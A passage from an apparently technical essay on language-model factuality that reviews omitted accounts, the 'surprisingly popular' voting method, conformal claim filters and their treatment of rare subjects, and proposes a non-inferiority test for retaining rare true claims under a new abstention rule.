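| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 52.2% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.0% | 64.1% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 1.4% | 24.3% | 74.3% |

Even the best of the 32 models, Kimi K3, left out one account on nearly half the questions. Pan and colleagues then counted the documents supporting each account in a public collection of web text. An increase of one standard deviation in documents for the less common account was associated with a 15-point rise in the share of answers that gave both accounts, and the same increase for the more common account with a 4-point fall. These are correlations, and the models' training data may differ from the public collection.

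Reasoning before answering raised the share of complete answers by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol but slightly lowered it for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. One of these two models gave both 1817 and 1818 as reported birth years for Frederick Douglass when it answered directly, but only 1818 when it reasoned first.

Different models also kept different accounts. Choosing the best of the 32 models' answers to each question would have given both accounts on 81.2% of the questions. A rule that requires models to agree would probably discard many accounts that only a few of them give.

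An omitted account can be false, however. Pan and colleagues verified that reliable sources supported each account, but such sources can be wrong. Models that gave both dates for Mother Teresa's birth typically explained that she was born on 26 August and baptised on the 27th, so a model that gave only the 26th had the birth date right. The experiment also included no abstention rule, so it measured only omissions that occur before any such rule is applied.

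### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Voting among people has a similar weakness. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, argue that it favours widely shared information over specialised knowledge. They propose asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then picking the answer that gets more votes than predicted.

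Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes. Suppose 80% say yes and expect 95% of people to agree, while the 20% who know about Harrisburg say no but expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%.

The "surprisingly popular" method picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. If only 80% say yes when people predicted a higher share, the method picks "no." When Prelec and colleagues asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, "yes" got more votes than predicted, so the method kept the correct majority answer.

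To explain why this works, Prelec and colleagues imagine two possible worlds. In the world where Philadelphia is the capital, 90% of people would say yes, and in the world where it isn't, 60% would. People who know these percentages but are unsure which world they live in will predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, below the predictions, so the answer is no.

On state capitals, the method made 48% fewer wrong decisions than majority voting. Across all 490 items in the studies, which also covered general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, it made 21% fewer. The method needs some people who know the truth and expect to be outnumbered, as well as useful predictions of how others will answer. An economist quoted by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences pointed out that if people have no idea what others think and their predictions split evenly, the method just returns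 the majority answer.

The surprisingly popular method has not worked reliably with language models so far. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues applied it to each model's own answers on BoolQ, accuracy ranged from 1.1 points below majority voting to 2.2 points above, differences too small to mean much with 100 questions. The researchers suggest that groups of models rarely contain an informed minority that expects the majority to be wrong. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 code-review items. The surprisingly popular method and related rules were about one point less accurate than majority voting, and 150 questions from TruthfulQA and two other tests showed the same pattern.

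Ai and colleagues' theoretical argument against the method hardly applies to misconceptions. In their simulation with two possible answers and four sources that were right 60% to 90% of the time, the method scored 79.9%, compared with 85.1% for majority voting. Their version estimates the predictions from how often the sources agreed on other questions. The method was also designed to handle misconceptions that most sources share, and the simulated questions contained none.

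Liu did find that the surprisingly popular method and related methods reduced calibration error by 21% to 32% compared with majority voting, which matters for abstention. A developer could therefore use the vote to choose the answer and the predictions only to help decide whether to assert it.

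## Claim filters with statistical guarantees

The agreement rule in the earlier examples required eight matching answers out of ten, but that threshold was arbitrary. Conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in 2024, uses labelled examples to set the threshold so that the surviving claims are all true with a probability the developer chooses. The method works with any evidence score.

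### Setting the threshold

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, describe the procedure before extending it. It has four steps:

1. Collect a model's answers to a sample of questions, split each answer into claims, and label every claim true or false.
2. Give every claim an evidence score.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. This is the score of the answer's highest-scoring false claim.
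4. Sort these n thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate the developer will accept.

The system then deletes every claim in a new answer that does not score above this threshold.

Suppose a developer has nine labelled answers, five about famous battles and four about village councils. The scores are invented.

| Subject | Score of the highest-scoring false claim in each answer |
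|---|---|
| Battles | no false claims, 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 |
| Village councils | 0.40, 0.60, 0.70, 0.85 |

For a reliability of 80%, α is 0.2 and k is 10 × 0.8 = 8. An answer with no false claims ranks lowest, so the eighth-lowest of the nine values is 0.70, and the system deletes every claim that scores 0.70 or less.

This works if a new, tenth answer comes from the same mix of questions as the first nine. The score of its highest-scoring false claim is then equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten answers' top false-claim scores. It has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, and whenever it is, the threshold removes all the false claims in the new answer.

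### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that

P(the filtered answer contains no false claim) ≥ 1 − α.

The condition applies to whole answers, so it is hard to meet. If an answer keeps 20 claims and each independently has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all 20 are true is only 82%. Below, "reliability" means the share of filtered answers that meet the condition.

The guarantee holds no matter how bad the evidence score is. If the scores were random numbers, some false claims would score near the top, so the threshold would rise to exclude them and the filter would delete almost everything. This still satisfies the guarantee, because an empty answer contains no false claims and so counts as a success.

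In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) filtered answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to real search queries from the Natural Questions collection after several rounds of document search. The filter achieved 96.4% reliability against a 95% target, mostly by deleting whole answers. Only 9.7% of the filtered answers still contained any claims, and documents fully supported only 71.7% of those.

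The guarantee also assumes that new questions resemble the labelled ones. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a filter without meeting this assumption in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, calibrating it on easier medical questions and applying it to harder ones. With an 80% target, reliability in three groups of questions was 68%, 65% and 77%. Reweighting the labelled answers to resemble the harder questions brought two of the three groups much closer to the target. A filter calibrated mainly on well-known subjects could miss its target in the same way on obscure ones.

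### Average and group guarantees

Even when the questions match, the guarantee holds only on average across them. In the example, the 0.70 threshold removes every false claim from all five battle answers but only three of the four council answers. A developer who wants 80% reliability for each subject can calibrate each group separately. With five battle answers, k is 6 × 0.8 = 4.8, rounded up to 5, so the threshold is 0.55. With four council answers, k is 5 × 0.8 = 4, so the threshold is 0.85.

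The next table applies both approaches to two new answers whose true claims have identical scores.

| New answer | Scores of its true claims | Kept with one threshold | Kept with group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Village council | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The single threshold gives equal retention across groups but unequal reliability. Using group thresholds to equalize reliability makes retention unequal, which is the conflict between equal accuracy and equal retention described earlier. It arises here because false claims about councils score higher.

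In a small group, k can also be larger than the number of labelled answers. No threshold is then high enough to give the guarantee, so the filter has to delete everything. A 90% guarantee needs at least 9 labelled answers in each group, a 95% guarantee needs 19, and a 99% guarantee needs 99. If a developer has only 15 labelled answers about village councils, a filter with a separate 95% guarantee for that group would delete every claim about them, however good the evidence.

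Developers can merge small groups to avoid this. When Noh and colleagues divided answers into 24 groups, reliability in each group varied widely from run to run. Merging groups with similar scores into eight clusters made the results steadier, but the target no longer strictly applied to each original group. An exact guarantee for every individual question is impossible without strong assumptions about the data.

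### The page-view experiment

Cherian and colleagues tested both kinds of guarantee on subjects of differing popularity. They sampled 8,516 names from Wikipedia and had GPT-3.5-Turbo write a short biography of each person. GPT-4o split the biographies into claims, and a language model labelled each claim by checking it against relevant Wikipedia passages. To compute the evidence score, they had GPT-3.5-Turbo write five more biographies of the same person. Each new biography counted +1 if it supported the claim, −1 if it contradicted it and 0 if it did not mention it, and the score was the average.

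These scores separated true claims from false ones so poorly that guaranteeing no false claims would have required deleting too much. Cherian and colleagues therefore counted a biography as a success if at most three false claims remained. They grouped the subjects of the biographies by how many views their Wikipedia pages received in January 2023, from fewer than 100 to a million or more.

The single threshold was substantially less reliable for the groups of people whom the training text probably covered less. When the threshold could vary with page views, reliability was close to the target in every group. The filter achieved this by keeping more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones.

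This is good evidence that making a filter equally reliable across subjects makes it stricter on rare ones. It doesn't show how many true claims about rare subjects the filter removed, because Cherian and colleagues counted the surviving claims without separating true from false, and GPT-3.5-Turbo probably made more mistakes about obscure people.

The labels could also exaggerate the difference. If a short Wikipedia page omits a true detail, the labelling model may mark the detail false. If that detail has a high evidence score, it raises the threshold for similar people, and the filter then deletes other true claims about them. Sparse sources can therefore cause the filter to remove rare true claims through calibration, even if the evidence score doesn't use documents.

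The group with fewer than 100 views was also small. It made up 1.5% of the biographies, or about 88 of the 5,890 used for calibration in each trial, which is enough to set a threshold but not precisely.

### Learned scores

A better evidence score lets a filter keep more claims under the same guarantee. For a set of medical questions, Cherian and colleagues combined four scores:

- agreement with repeated answers;
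- the model's stated probability that the claim is correct;
- the claim's position in the answer;
- the probability the model gives to "true" when asked to judge the claim.

A learning procedure adjusted the weights to keep as many claims as possible. With a 90% guarantee of no false claims, the average share of claims kept rose from 24% with the agreement score alone to 39% with the combination. Because the guarantee was the same, most of the additional claims were probably true.

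The procedure maximises the total number of claims kept, so a small group of obscure subjects has little influence on the weights. In a simulated task of predicting numbers, Cherian and colleagues found that learning under a guarantee that held only on average gave very poor reliability on the hardest cases, a problem they avoided by learning under a guarantee that also covered those cases. A developer who learns a score should therefore build the guarantee for rare subjects into the learning rather than add it afterwards.

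### Adaptive levels

A filter can also change its reliability target from one answer to the next. Cherian and colleagues chose a target for each medical answer, aiming to keep at least 70% of its claims, and reported that target to the reader as a probability.

In one example, GPT-3.5-Turbo was asked how often someone needs a shingles vaccine, and its answer covered the recommended age, the number of doses and the gap between them. The filter removed nearly the whole answer with a 90% guarantee but kept nearly all of it with a 63% guarantee. The 63% version also used a learned score, so the lower guarantee does not explain all of the difference.

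The reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and were well calibrated.

Instead of deleting claims about rare subjects, this approach states a weaker guarantee, much as a support label does for a single claim. Readers could easily mistake a 63% chance that an answer contains nothing false for a statement that 63% of its claims are true. If the answer made five independent claims, each equally likely to be true, each would have a 91% chance of being true.

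Noh and colleagues object that a variable target is unsuitable for high-stakes uses such as medicine, which need fixed, high reliability. They tested the adaptive method on 2,000 of the same biographies, this time allowing no false claims. It kept 26% of the claims with 72% reliability, while their own method kept 28% with 90% reliability. As with support labels, the right choice depends on how much harm a mistake could do.

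### Groups that overlap

Page views alone miss many subjects that are rare by other measures. Groups based on several measures of rarity would overlap, unlike the page-view groups. Liu and Wu (2024) studied guarantees for overlapping groups in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*. They used demographic groups, such as biographies of men and of women, and found that standard guarantees held on average but failed within some groups.

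One of their remedies, multivalid conformal prediction, repeatedly corrects the threshold. It starts with a single threshold for everyone and finds the group with the largest weighted error, which is

the group's share of the data × (target reliability − actual reliability)².

It then recalculates the threshold for that group and repeats the process until the largest weighted error stops falling.

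Because of the weighting, the procedure can leave rare subjects until last. A group with 1.5% of the data and a shortfall of 20 percentage points has a weighted error of 0.015 × 0.2² = 0.0006. A group with half the data and a shortfall of 4 points has a weighted error of 0.0008, so the procedure corrects the larger group first and could stop before it reaches the smaller one. A developer concerned about rare subjects should therefore check reliability on those subjects directly.

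Multicalibration applies the same idea to individual claims by requiring their scores to be calibrated within every group. Its formal definition allows larger errors in smaller groups, so it too protects rare subjects less. Liu and Wu found that using group information consistently improved both the claim scores and the answer guarantees within groups, while preserving the guarantees for the whole dataset.

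Stronger guarantees can make a filter discard many more claims. Noh and colleagues tested a filter whose guarantee had to hold within ranges of scores as well as within groups. With an 80% target, it kept 3% to 11% of the claims in each group of biographies, while their own method kept 40% to 45%.

### Scores from several models

That method uses three language models to estimate the probability that each claim is true and learns how much weight to give each model's estimate. It also changes the filter's stopping rule. In its ideal form, the filter ranks an answer's claims from most to least probable and keeps them in that order until the next claim would bring the product of their probabilities below a limit. If the probabilities are 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, the running products are 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.51, so with a limit of 0.8 the filter keeps the first three claims. If the claims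 are independent, the product is the probability that all the kept claims are true.

Whether a claim survives therefore depends on the other claims in the answer. With a limit of 0.8, a claim with a probability of 0.9 would survive alone but not after a dozen claims with probabilities of 0.98, because their product is already below 0.8. This could affect obscure details about famous people, since those details share an answer with many better-known facts.

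Noh and colleagues report results by page views, which makes theirs the most relevant of the 2026 studies. The table shows the share of all claims that each method kept, with an 80% target and no false claims allowed.

| Method | Least-viewed people | Middle group | Most-viewed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Cherian and colleagues, fixed target | 18% | 19% | 20% |
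| Noh and colleagues | 36% | 46% | 51% |

The single threshold kept almost nothing in any group, yet its reliability was only 74% for the least-viewed people, compared with 84% and 85% for the other two groups. The multi-model method kept far more claims in every group, but the most-viewed people benefited most. The gap between the least-viewed and most-viewed groups was 15 points, compared with 2 points for the method of Cherian and colleagues.

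Whether the 15-point gap reflects suppressed truths depends on how many of the claims were true to begin with. Suppose no false claims passed, and 60% of the claims about the least-viewed people and 85% of those about the most-viewed were true. The filter would then have kept 60% of the true claims in both groups (36/60 and 51/85), so it would not have suppressed rare truths disproportionately. If instead 80% of the claims were true in both groups, which the published figures also allow, it would have kept 45% of the true claims about the least-viewed people and 64% of those about the most-viewed.

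At higher targets the gap mostly disappears because the filter deletes most claims from every group. With a 95% target, the multi-model method kept 11% of the claims about the least-viewed people and 12% in each of the other two groups. With a 90% target, it kept 21%, 24% and 24% in one comparison and 29%, 27% and 31% in another, so small gaps between the groups mean little.

### Filtering answers based on retrieved documents

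Searching for documents does not remove the cost of a strict guarantee. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, tested a system in which the language model decides whether to search again or stop, up to a limit of three searches. It then writes an answer, and the filter scores each claim against the retrieved passages:

score = the highest value, over all passages, of (similarity of passage to search query × similarity of passage to claim).

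For example, a passage with similarities of 0.8 and 0.9 gives the claim a score of 0.72. Only the best passage counts, so a claim found in one document can score as highly as a claim found in fifty. This makes the score better suited to rare but true claims than the two-source rule is. However, a passage can be similar to a claim without supporting it. A passage with the correct date of a council meeting may be very similar to a claim that gives the wrong date.

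The next table shows the results with a 95% target. The last two columns are approximate. They come from the earlier formula for converting accuracy into retention, applied to the published shares of supported claims before and after filtering.

| Model and question set | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 36.5% | 23.6% | 26% | 5% |
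| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 17.2% | 10.7% | 13% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 51.2% | 43.2% | 48% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 38.7% | 27.1% | 30% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 21.0% | 11.8% | 13% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 60.2% | 39.1% | 44% | 7% |

The share of claims kept ranged from 10.72% to 43.16%. If support is a fair guide to truth, the filter withheld more than half of the true claims in every test, and 87% of them on Natural Questions. Each model judged the support for its own claims, so small differences between the two models mean little.

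One reason for these losses is that Rehman and Yeh calibrated on only 30 labelled answers at a time. With a 95% target, k is 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, which rounds up to 30, so the threshold is the highest score of any unsupported claim in the calibration set. If one false claim scores unusually high, or one high-scoring true claim is wrongly labelled as unsupported, the filter can delete most claims in later answers.

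Less strict targets removed far fewer claims. With an 80% target, GPT-6 Luna's answers kept 93% of their claims on HotpotQA and 98% on TriviaQA. Documents had fully supported 81% and 85% of the unfiltered answers, so few claims had to be removed. On Natural Questions, where documents had fully supported 65% of the unfiltered answers, the same target left 63% of the claims. A guarantee removes many claims where the model is unreliable to begin with, as it often is on rare subjects.

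Rehman and Yeh did not report results by rarity. They also selected only questions with an answer and usable evidence on Wikipedia, which excluded the least documented facts.

### Allowing a share of false claims

A guarantee of no false claims counts an answer with one error in twenty claims as a complete failure. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the average share of kept claims that are false. This share is harder to control because a stricter threshold can increase it. Suppose an answer has true claims scored 0.9 and 0.7 and a false one scored 0.8. If all three are kept, one third are false, but raising the threshold to 0.75 removes a true claim and increases the share to one half. The method starts with the strictest threshold and relaxes it only as long as the average error share, with a safety margin, stays within the limit.

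On the medical answers from Cherian and colleagues' study, the method kept the error share at or below the limit and retained at least as many true claims as the two alternatives tested, often many more. Prinster and colleagues reported retention only as an average over all questions.

None of these studies reports the retention of true claims separately for rare and common subjects. Noh and colleagues divide their results by page views but count true and false claims together. Prinster and colleagues count true claims without dividing them by rarity. The biography data already contain a label and a score for every claim and a page-view count for every person, so researchers could calculate the retention of true claims by popularity without collecting new answers. However, the labels would be least trustworthy for the people with the shortest pages.

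## A non-inferiority test for rare-fact retention

A developer who replaces an abstention rule usually wants the system to make fewer false claims, but the new rule may also withhold more true claims about rare subjects. A non-inferiority test, a method used in medicine, can check for this loss. It tests whether the new rule's retention of these true claims is worse than the old rule's by more than a fixed amount. This amount, called the non-inferiority margin, is the largest loss of retention that the developer will accept.

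### What ordinary checks miss

An overall retention rate can hide a large loss of rare facts. Suppose a system has 10,000 true candidate claims, and 500 of them (5%) concern rare subjects. If a new rule withholds 100 more of those 500, rare-fact retention falls by 20 percentage points, but overall retention falls by only 1 point. If the rule also lets through an additional 105 true claims about common subjects, overall retention rises slightly. A random sample of 420 true claims would contain only about 21 rare ones, so the developer has to collect rare claims deliberately.

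A separate test of rare claims can still miss a large loss if it includes too few claims. Suppose a developer runs the old and new rules on 100 true rare claims. The new rule withholds six that the old rule let through, and lets through four that the old rule withheld. Retention has fallen by 2 percentage points, which is far from statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true changes that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a loss of 8.2 points to a gain of 4.2. The developer could accurately report "no significant drop" even if the new rule withholds an extra eight in every hundred true rare claims.

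Biologists often make the same mistake. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, but never for it. Larger studies also miss real effects. *Replication of null results* points out that a study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size (80% power) will miss that effect 20% of the time.

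### How drug trials handle the problem

Drug researchers often cannot compare a new drug with a placebo, because withholding an existing drug that saves lives would be unethical. Instead, they compare the two drugs and try to show that the new one is not much worse. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the method in its guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). A checklist for reporting such trials has existed since 2006.

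The test reverses the usual burden of proof. Its null hypothesis, which researchers assume until they have enough evidence to reject it, is that the new drug is worse by at least the margin. They reject it only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. A drug that is worse by the full margin then has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, so statisticians call this a one-sided 2.5% test. A small trial gives a wide interval, which makes the new drug less likely to pass.

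The FDA's example is reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials had shown that an older drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by about 2.6 percentage points, and by at least 2.1 on a cautious estimate. The FDA wanted any new drug to keep at least half of that benefit, so it set the margin at 1.05 points, half of the cautious estimate. A trial ruled out an increase in the death rate that large, and the FDA approved reteplase.

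Technology companies use the same kind of test when they change their products. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify decides whether to release a change. At least one "success metric" must improve, and every "guardrail metric" must pass a non-inferiority test. For example, if a change is meant to increase music listening, Spotify might also test that it does not reduce podcast listening by more than a set amount.

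### Two requirements for a new rule

An abstention rule can follow the same pattern, with false claims as the success metric and rare-fact retention as the guardrail. Let R_old and R_new be the shares of true rare claims that the old and new rules let through, and let M be the margin. The null hypothesis for retention is

R_old − R_new ≥ M.

The developer adopts the new rule only if

1. it asserts significantly fewer false claims than the old rule, and
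2. the data reject the null hypothesis for retention.

Both requirements are necessary, because a rule that withholds everything meets the first and a rule that asserts everything meets the second. The developer should also report false claims about rare subjects separately. Otherwise a rule could pass by letting through more rare claims, both true and false, while reducing errors about common subjects.

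Running several tests normally requires a stricter standard in each, because every extra test adds another chance of passing by luck. That correction is unnecessary when a rule has to pass all of them. Suppose a new rule truly loses 5 points of retention, which is equal to the margin. It passes the retention test at most 2.5% of the time, and requiring it to pass a second test cannot make its adoption more likely. The same reasoning applies to a rule that does not reduce false claims. Schultzberg and colleagues prove this for any number of guardrails.

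The correction is needed for power instead, because a good rule has more chances to fail when it must pass every test. If each of two tests has 90% power, the chance of passing both could be as low as 80%. To guarantee 90% power for the two together, each test needs 95% power. With ten independent guardrails at 80% power each, a harmless change would pass them all only 11% of the time.

A developer who tries many rules on the same test data also needs to correct for multiple comparisons. If 20 rules each lose exactly 5 points and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes the retention test is about 40%. Developers should therefore choose the rule and its threshold on other data, and use the test set only for the final candidate.

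### Where the margin comes from

The margin depends on v, the number of true claims the developer would give up to avoid one false one.

Take N rare candidate claims, of which a share π are true, and suppose the new rule is expected to lower the leak rate for rare falsehoods by ΔL. It then avoids N(1 − π)ΔL errors. If retention falls by M, it withholds NπM more truths. The gain and the loss balance when

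M = v × ΔL × (1 − π) / π.

The table shows this break-even loss when half of the rare candidates are true and the leak rate falls by 5 points.

| Withheld truths that one avoided error is worth | Break-even loss of retention | Half of the break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 points | 1.25 points |
| 1 | 5 points | 2.5 points |
| 2 | 10 points | 5 points |
| 4 | 20 points | 10 points |

At the break-even loss, the new rule does no net good, so the margin should be smaller. The FDA similarly distinguishes the loss that would cancel a drug's whole benefit from the largest loss that is clinically acceptable. In heart-disease trials, researchers usually set the acceptable loss at half the loss that would cancel the benefit. With v at 2, halving the break-even loss gives a margin of 5 points.

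A developer who has chosen a threshold has implicitly chosen v, because v is the penalty L in the exam version of Chow's rule. A threshold of 0.8 implies that avoiding one error is worth withholding four true claims.

One value of v cannot suit every claim, because some errors do far more harm than others. Separate margins for separate uses would help, but each margin would need its own test.

The formula counts only errors about rare subjects because the people who benefit from fewer errors may not be the people who lose the rare truths. Suppose a rule also avoids 100 errors about common subjects. With v at 2, counting them would justify withholding 200 more rare truths, which could be most of the rare truths the system has.

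Another objection is that the calculation relies on a benefit the new rule has not yet shown. The FDA allows a wider margin for a drug with another important advantage, such as fewer side effects. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is stricter. Its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) rejects assumed advantages as a reason for a wider margin when researchers plan a trial. It also warns against choosing a margin just because a trial of practical size could meet it. A developer can address the concern about assumed advantages by requiring evidence that the new rule reduces errors by at least the amount assumed in setting the margin. In the example, the whole confidence interval for the fall in the leak rate would have to lie above 5 points.

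A margin in percentage points also allows a larger relative increase in the suppression rate when retention is high. Losing 5 points raises the suppression rate from 20% to 25% if retention was 80%, but from 2% to 7% if it was 98%.

*Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials*, a review of 273 medical trials, found that researchers often did not report why they had chosen their margin, and that only 17.2% of the margins were based on historical evidence. These problems are reasons to publish the margin and its derivation before the test, but not to do without a margin. A developer who adopts a rule without one still accepts some loss, but does not know how much.

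### How many claims the test needs

Suppose the old rule retains 80% of true rare claims, the margin is 5 points, and the developer wants a one-sided 2.5% test with 90% power. If each rule is tried on its own sample of claims, each sample needs

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 1,345.

The values 1.96 and 1.28 are the standard normal values for the 2.5% error rate and the 90% power. The developer would need about 2,690 verified true claims in total, and verifying rare claims is slow.

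A paired test is much cheaper. Both rules judge the same claims, and only the claims they treat differently provide information about the change. If d is the share of claims whose outcome changes, the formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × d / 0.05².

If the two rules disagree on 10% of the claims, n is about 420. The sample can be smaller because the rules are similar. Two unrelated rules that each retained 80% of the claims would disagree on 32% of them, and the paired formula would then also give 1,345.

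A developer can estimate d from a small pilot. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses the same approach to compare language models with versions compressed to save memory. Across 1,707 comparisons, a median of 12% of test items switched from right to wrong or the reverse. Compression is a different kind of change, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that 10% is not wildly optimistic.

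The requirement is sensitive to the assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row changes one assumption in the paired example.

| Assumption | True rare claims needed |
|---|---|
| The example above | 420 |
| 95% power instead of 90% | 520 |
| 20% of outcomes change instead of 10% | 840 |
| The new rule really loses 2 points instead of none | 1,170 |
| A margin of 2 points instead of 5 | 2,630 |

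The fourth row matters most for realistic planning because the basic formula assumes that the new rule loses nothing, and a stricter rule probably loses something. A developer who expects a small loss and still wants a good chance of passing needs a much larger test.

### Reading the result

The change in retention is the number of claims gained minus the number lost, divided by n. Its standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate, is

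√(lost + gained − (lost − gained)² / n) / n.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The table applies a 5-point margin to four invented results.

| True rare claims | Lost | Gained | Change in retention | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 420 | 25 | 19 | −1.4 points | −4.5 to +1.7 | Passes |
| 420 | 40 | 10 | −7.1 points | −10.4 to −3.9 | Fails |
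| 420 | 30 | 20 | −2.4 points | −5.7 to +0.9 | Fails |
| 2,000 | 110 | 60 | −2.5 points | −3.8 to −1.2 | Passes |

In the first row, the lower limit of −4.5 points is just inside the margin. The second rule clearly loses rare truths. The third would have passed an ordinary check because it shows no statistically significant drop, but the data cannot rule out a loss of more than 5 points.

The last rule passes even though it almost certainly withholds more rare truths than the old one, because non-inferior means only "not worse by as much as the margin". Spotify's full decision rule would block this change, because it also rejects any change that makes a guardrail metric significantly worse. But a developer who had set the margin by weighing truths against errors might reasonably accept the change.

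The net change can also hide which claims were lost and which were gained. In Singh's data, 145 of the 1,707 comparisons showed identical accuracy before and after compression, yet in 128 of those the models differed on which items they got right. The first rule in the table lost 25 true claims and gained 19 different ones. If all 25 came from council minutes, the rule has a problem that can't be seen in the net change, so the developer should read the lost claims as well as count them.

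The false claims need a similar calculation. Suppose that among 420 false rare claims, the new rule withholds 50 that the old one asserted and asserts 10 that the old one withheld. The leak rate then falls by 9.5 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 13.0. This reduction is significant and larger than the 5 points assumed in setting the margin.

### Several claims about one entity

Claims about the same entity tend to pass or fail together. If a new evidence score depends on whether the model recognises a village's name, the system could suppress every true claim about a village with an unfamiliar name. Five claims about one village therefore provide less information than one claim about each of five villages.

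With m claims per entity and a correlation of ρ between the changes in their outcomes, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five claims per entity and a correlation of 0.3 between claims about the same entity, the design effect is 2.2, so the test needs about 924 claims spread over roughly 185 entities instead of 420 unrelated claims.

Ignoring the correlation can reverse the result. If the first rule in the table had been tested on 84 entities with five claims each, its interval would be about 1.5 times as wide (the square root of 2.2). The lower limit would fall from −4.5 to −6.0 points, and the rule would fail the test.

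*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) derives a non-inferiority test for two models judged on the same clustered data. Another method is to resample whole entities at random many times and measure how much the result varies. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) discusses clustering in tests grouped by software project and warns that resampling does not solve the problem when there are very few groups. When claims about one entity are strongly correlated, a developer gains more by adding entities than by adding claims about the same ones.

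### Collecting verified rare truths

Retention counts only candidate claims, so the developer should first run the system with its abstention rule switched off and record each claim with its evidence scores. The developer can then apply both rules to the same claims. If the system proposes the right answer to 40% of the questions, the developer needs about 1,050 questions to obtain 420 true claims. If a model abstains because of its training, there is no rule to switch off, but the developer can forbid abstention in the prompt, although this may also change the answers.

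There are three main sources of verified rare truths, and each has a weakness.

Wilcox and colleagues drew their Arctic questions from primary research, which contains many findings that few other documents repeat. Each question should be checked by a specialist and should ask about what a study measured, because the study's wider conclusion may be wrong. A finding published after a model was trained tests only the rule's use of retrieved documents, because the model could not have learned it.

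Archives hold facts that may appear in only one document, such as a set of council minutes, a parish register or a court record. A person can verify such a fact by reading the original. The test set should leave out facts about private individuals, because a system may have good reasons to withhold them that are unrelated to evidence.

The third method starts with well-known facts and hides most of their evidence. For example, a developer could take a fact that appears in 50 documents in a search collection, remove all but one of them, and compare the rule's decisions before and after. The claim is known to be true and only its documentation changes, so this isolates the effect of thin documentation better than comparing a claim about a famous battle with one about a village council. But the model may still remember the fact from training, so the method suits scores based on documents and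 is a weak test of scores based on the model's recall. Using all three methods would be safer than relying on any one of them.

The set should stay private. If the developer publishes it, the facts will appear in more documents and stop being rare, and later models may learn them.

### Matching false claims to true ones

Each rare truth should have a false counterpart on a similar subject, with the same type of answer and about the same number of documents. For example, if the council closed the footbridge, the false claim might be that it closed the car park. Without this matching, a rule could seem to separate truths from falsehoods when it had only separated one kind of subject from another.

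The best false claims to test with are the system's own mistakes, because the leak rate concerns claims the system would actually have made. False claims that a person creates by editing true ones may be too easy to catch. A model that would never have named the car park will probably give that claim a low score, which makes the rule look better than it is.

The set also needs some false claims that appear in a document. A wrong date printed in a single newspaper report has as many supporting documents as a true claim found in one reliable record, so counting documents cannot distinguish the two. Widely repeated falsehoods still need to be counted separately.

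### Errors in the labels

Wrong labels are especially dangerous in a non-inferiority test. Careless measurement usually makes two treatments look more alike. In an ordinary trial this makes a new drug less likely to succeed, but in a non-inferiority trial it can help an inferior drug pass. Patients who take the other group's treatment have the same effect. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that when 10% of patients do this, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

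Label errors can make a retention test too lenient or too strict. Suppose 10% of the rare claims labelled true are really false, and both rules treat those claims identically. A real loss of 5 points then looks like 4.5, and the chance of wrongly passing the new rule roughly doubles to 5%. If the new rule is instead better at catching falsehoods and withholds an extra fifth of the mislabelled claims, its apparent loss rises by 2 points, so a good rule may fail.

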